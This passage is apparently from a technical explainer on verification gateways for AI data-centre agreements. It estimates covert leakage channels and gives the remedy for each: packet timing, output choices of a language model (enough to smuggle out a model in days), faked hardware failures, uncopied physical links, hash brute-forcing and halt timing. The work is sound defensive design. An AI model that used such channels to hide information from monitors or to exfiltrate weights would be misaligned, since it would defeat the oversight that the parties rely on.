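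An exact count of the bits that can leak covers only the program's code. A chip could send an extra bit that appears nowhere in the code, so someone also has to test the machine itself by watching what it sends.

### Copying every message

Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for data-centre traffic so that the Prover can do this. As on the link for verdicts, a splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier receives. The Prover recomputes each hash from its own records, and if the result exactly matches the hash in the copy, the device has added nothing to the contents. With its copy of the verdicts, the Prover could also check that every message has a ledger entry.

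Recomputing works best when there is only one right answer, but some parts of network traffic have to be unpredictable. For these, Cankaya and colleagues use a *coin-flip protocol*. Each side's machine commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal and combine their numbers. Neither side controls the result, and both can check that the gateway used it. The two governments could also pick days for spot checks this way. The protocol would not work for privacy noise, because a Verifier who knew the random number could remove the noise.

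Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much a Prover could smuggle out of its own data centre despite the gateway. A Verifier's device could use similar tricks to send the Prover's secrets out, and comparing the contents of messages would not reveal them:

- **Timing and order.** On a fast link, the number of packets sent in each hundredth of a second could carry about 19 bits, and their order could carry far more. The remedy is a fixed schedule with a fixed order.
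- **Choices between acceptable answers.** A language model's output can vary slightly when someone repeats the computation, so a check may have to tolerate small differences. These could carry about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that is 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate, a 500-token explanation of a failed verdict could hide 50 bits, more than the data centre's yearly budget. Repeating the computation exactly, bit for bit, would close this channel.
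- **Faked failures.** Breaking off an answer at a chosen point can carry about 13 bits. A cluster of that size would normally have about 96 hardware failures a day, which could together hide over 1,000 bits.
- **Links that nobody copies.** Radio signals, power lines and heat can all carry messages past the splitter.

Copying also can't detect a leak in the agreed program itself, since both sides' computers would produce the same revealing verdict. Cankaya's draft recommends at least three independently built computers, one of them trusted by a third party. That protects against a flaw in one machine, but not against a program that reveals too much on all of them.

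For links whose traffic nobody copies, the draft relies on guards and on sensors that the Verifier installs. The sensors send the Verifier only an alarm when they detect a violation. But someone who tampered with a sensor could leak information through the timing of its alarms, so the ledger needs to count alarms against the budget too.

### What audits and halts give away

Checking the budget produces records, which can also leak information. A hash of one day's load level does not hide that level, because the Verifier can hash all 1,024 levels and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues found a similar weakness in hashes of AI output. They estimate that one specialised machine could recover any plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens from its hash within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many network packets together. Before hashing a daily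 load level, the Prover could add a long random number that only it knows.

The charges can also leak information. If the charge for a written explanation depended on its contents and could take any of 1,000 values, each such charge in the ledger could give the Verifier another 10 bits. Fixed charges prevent this. A monthly audit that reports only "in order" or "not in order" can also leak up to 12 bits a year if it examines real loads. Testers can prevent that leak by using invented loads on a spare device, as Feng and Stiller did with their invented secrets.

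A halt can also leak information. If every charge is fixed in advance, both sides can work out when the budget will run out, and the Verifier learns nothing new from the halt. If the charges depend on the contents, the stream could stop on any of 365 days or not at all, which can leak up to log<sub>2</sub> 366 ≈ 8.5 bits. OCELOT's checker can refuse a message at four different points, so a Verifier who learned both the date and which check had failed could gain up to 10.5 bits in total.

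Unlike ADLER, a compliance device has no harmless text to fall back on when its budget runs out, so the parties would have to use fixed charges or set aside bits for the halt at the start of the year. Cankaya's draft leaves open how much leakage to accept from technical failures and repeated attempts, and what kind of alarm channel could be secure enough to report that the two sides' machines disagree.
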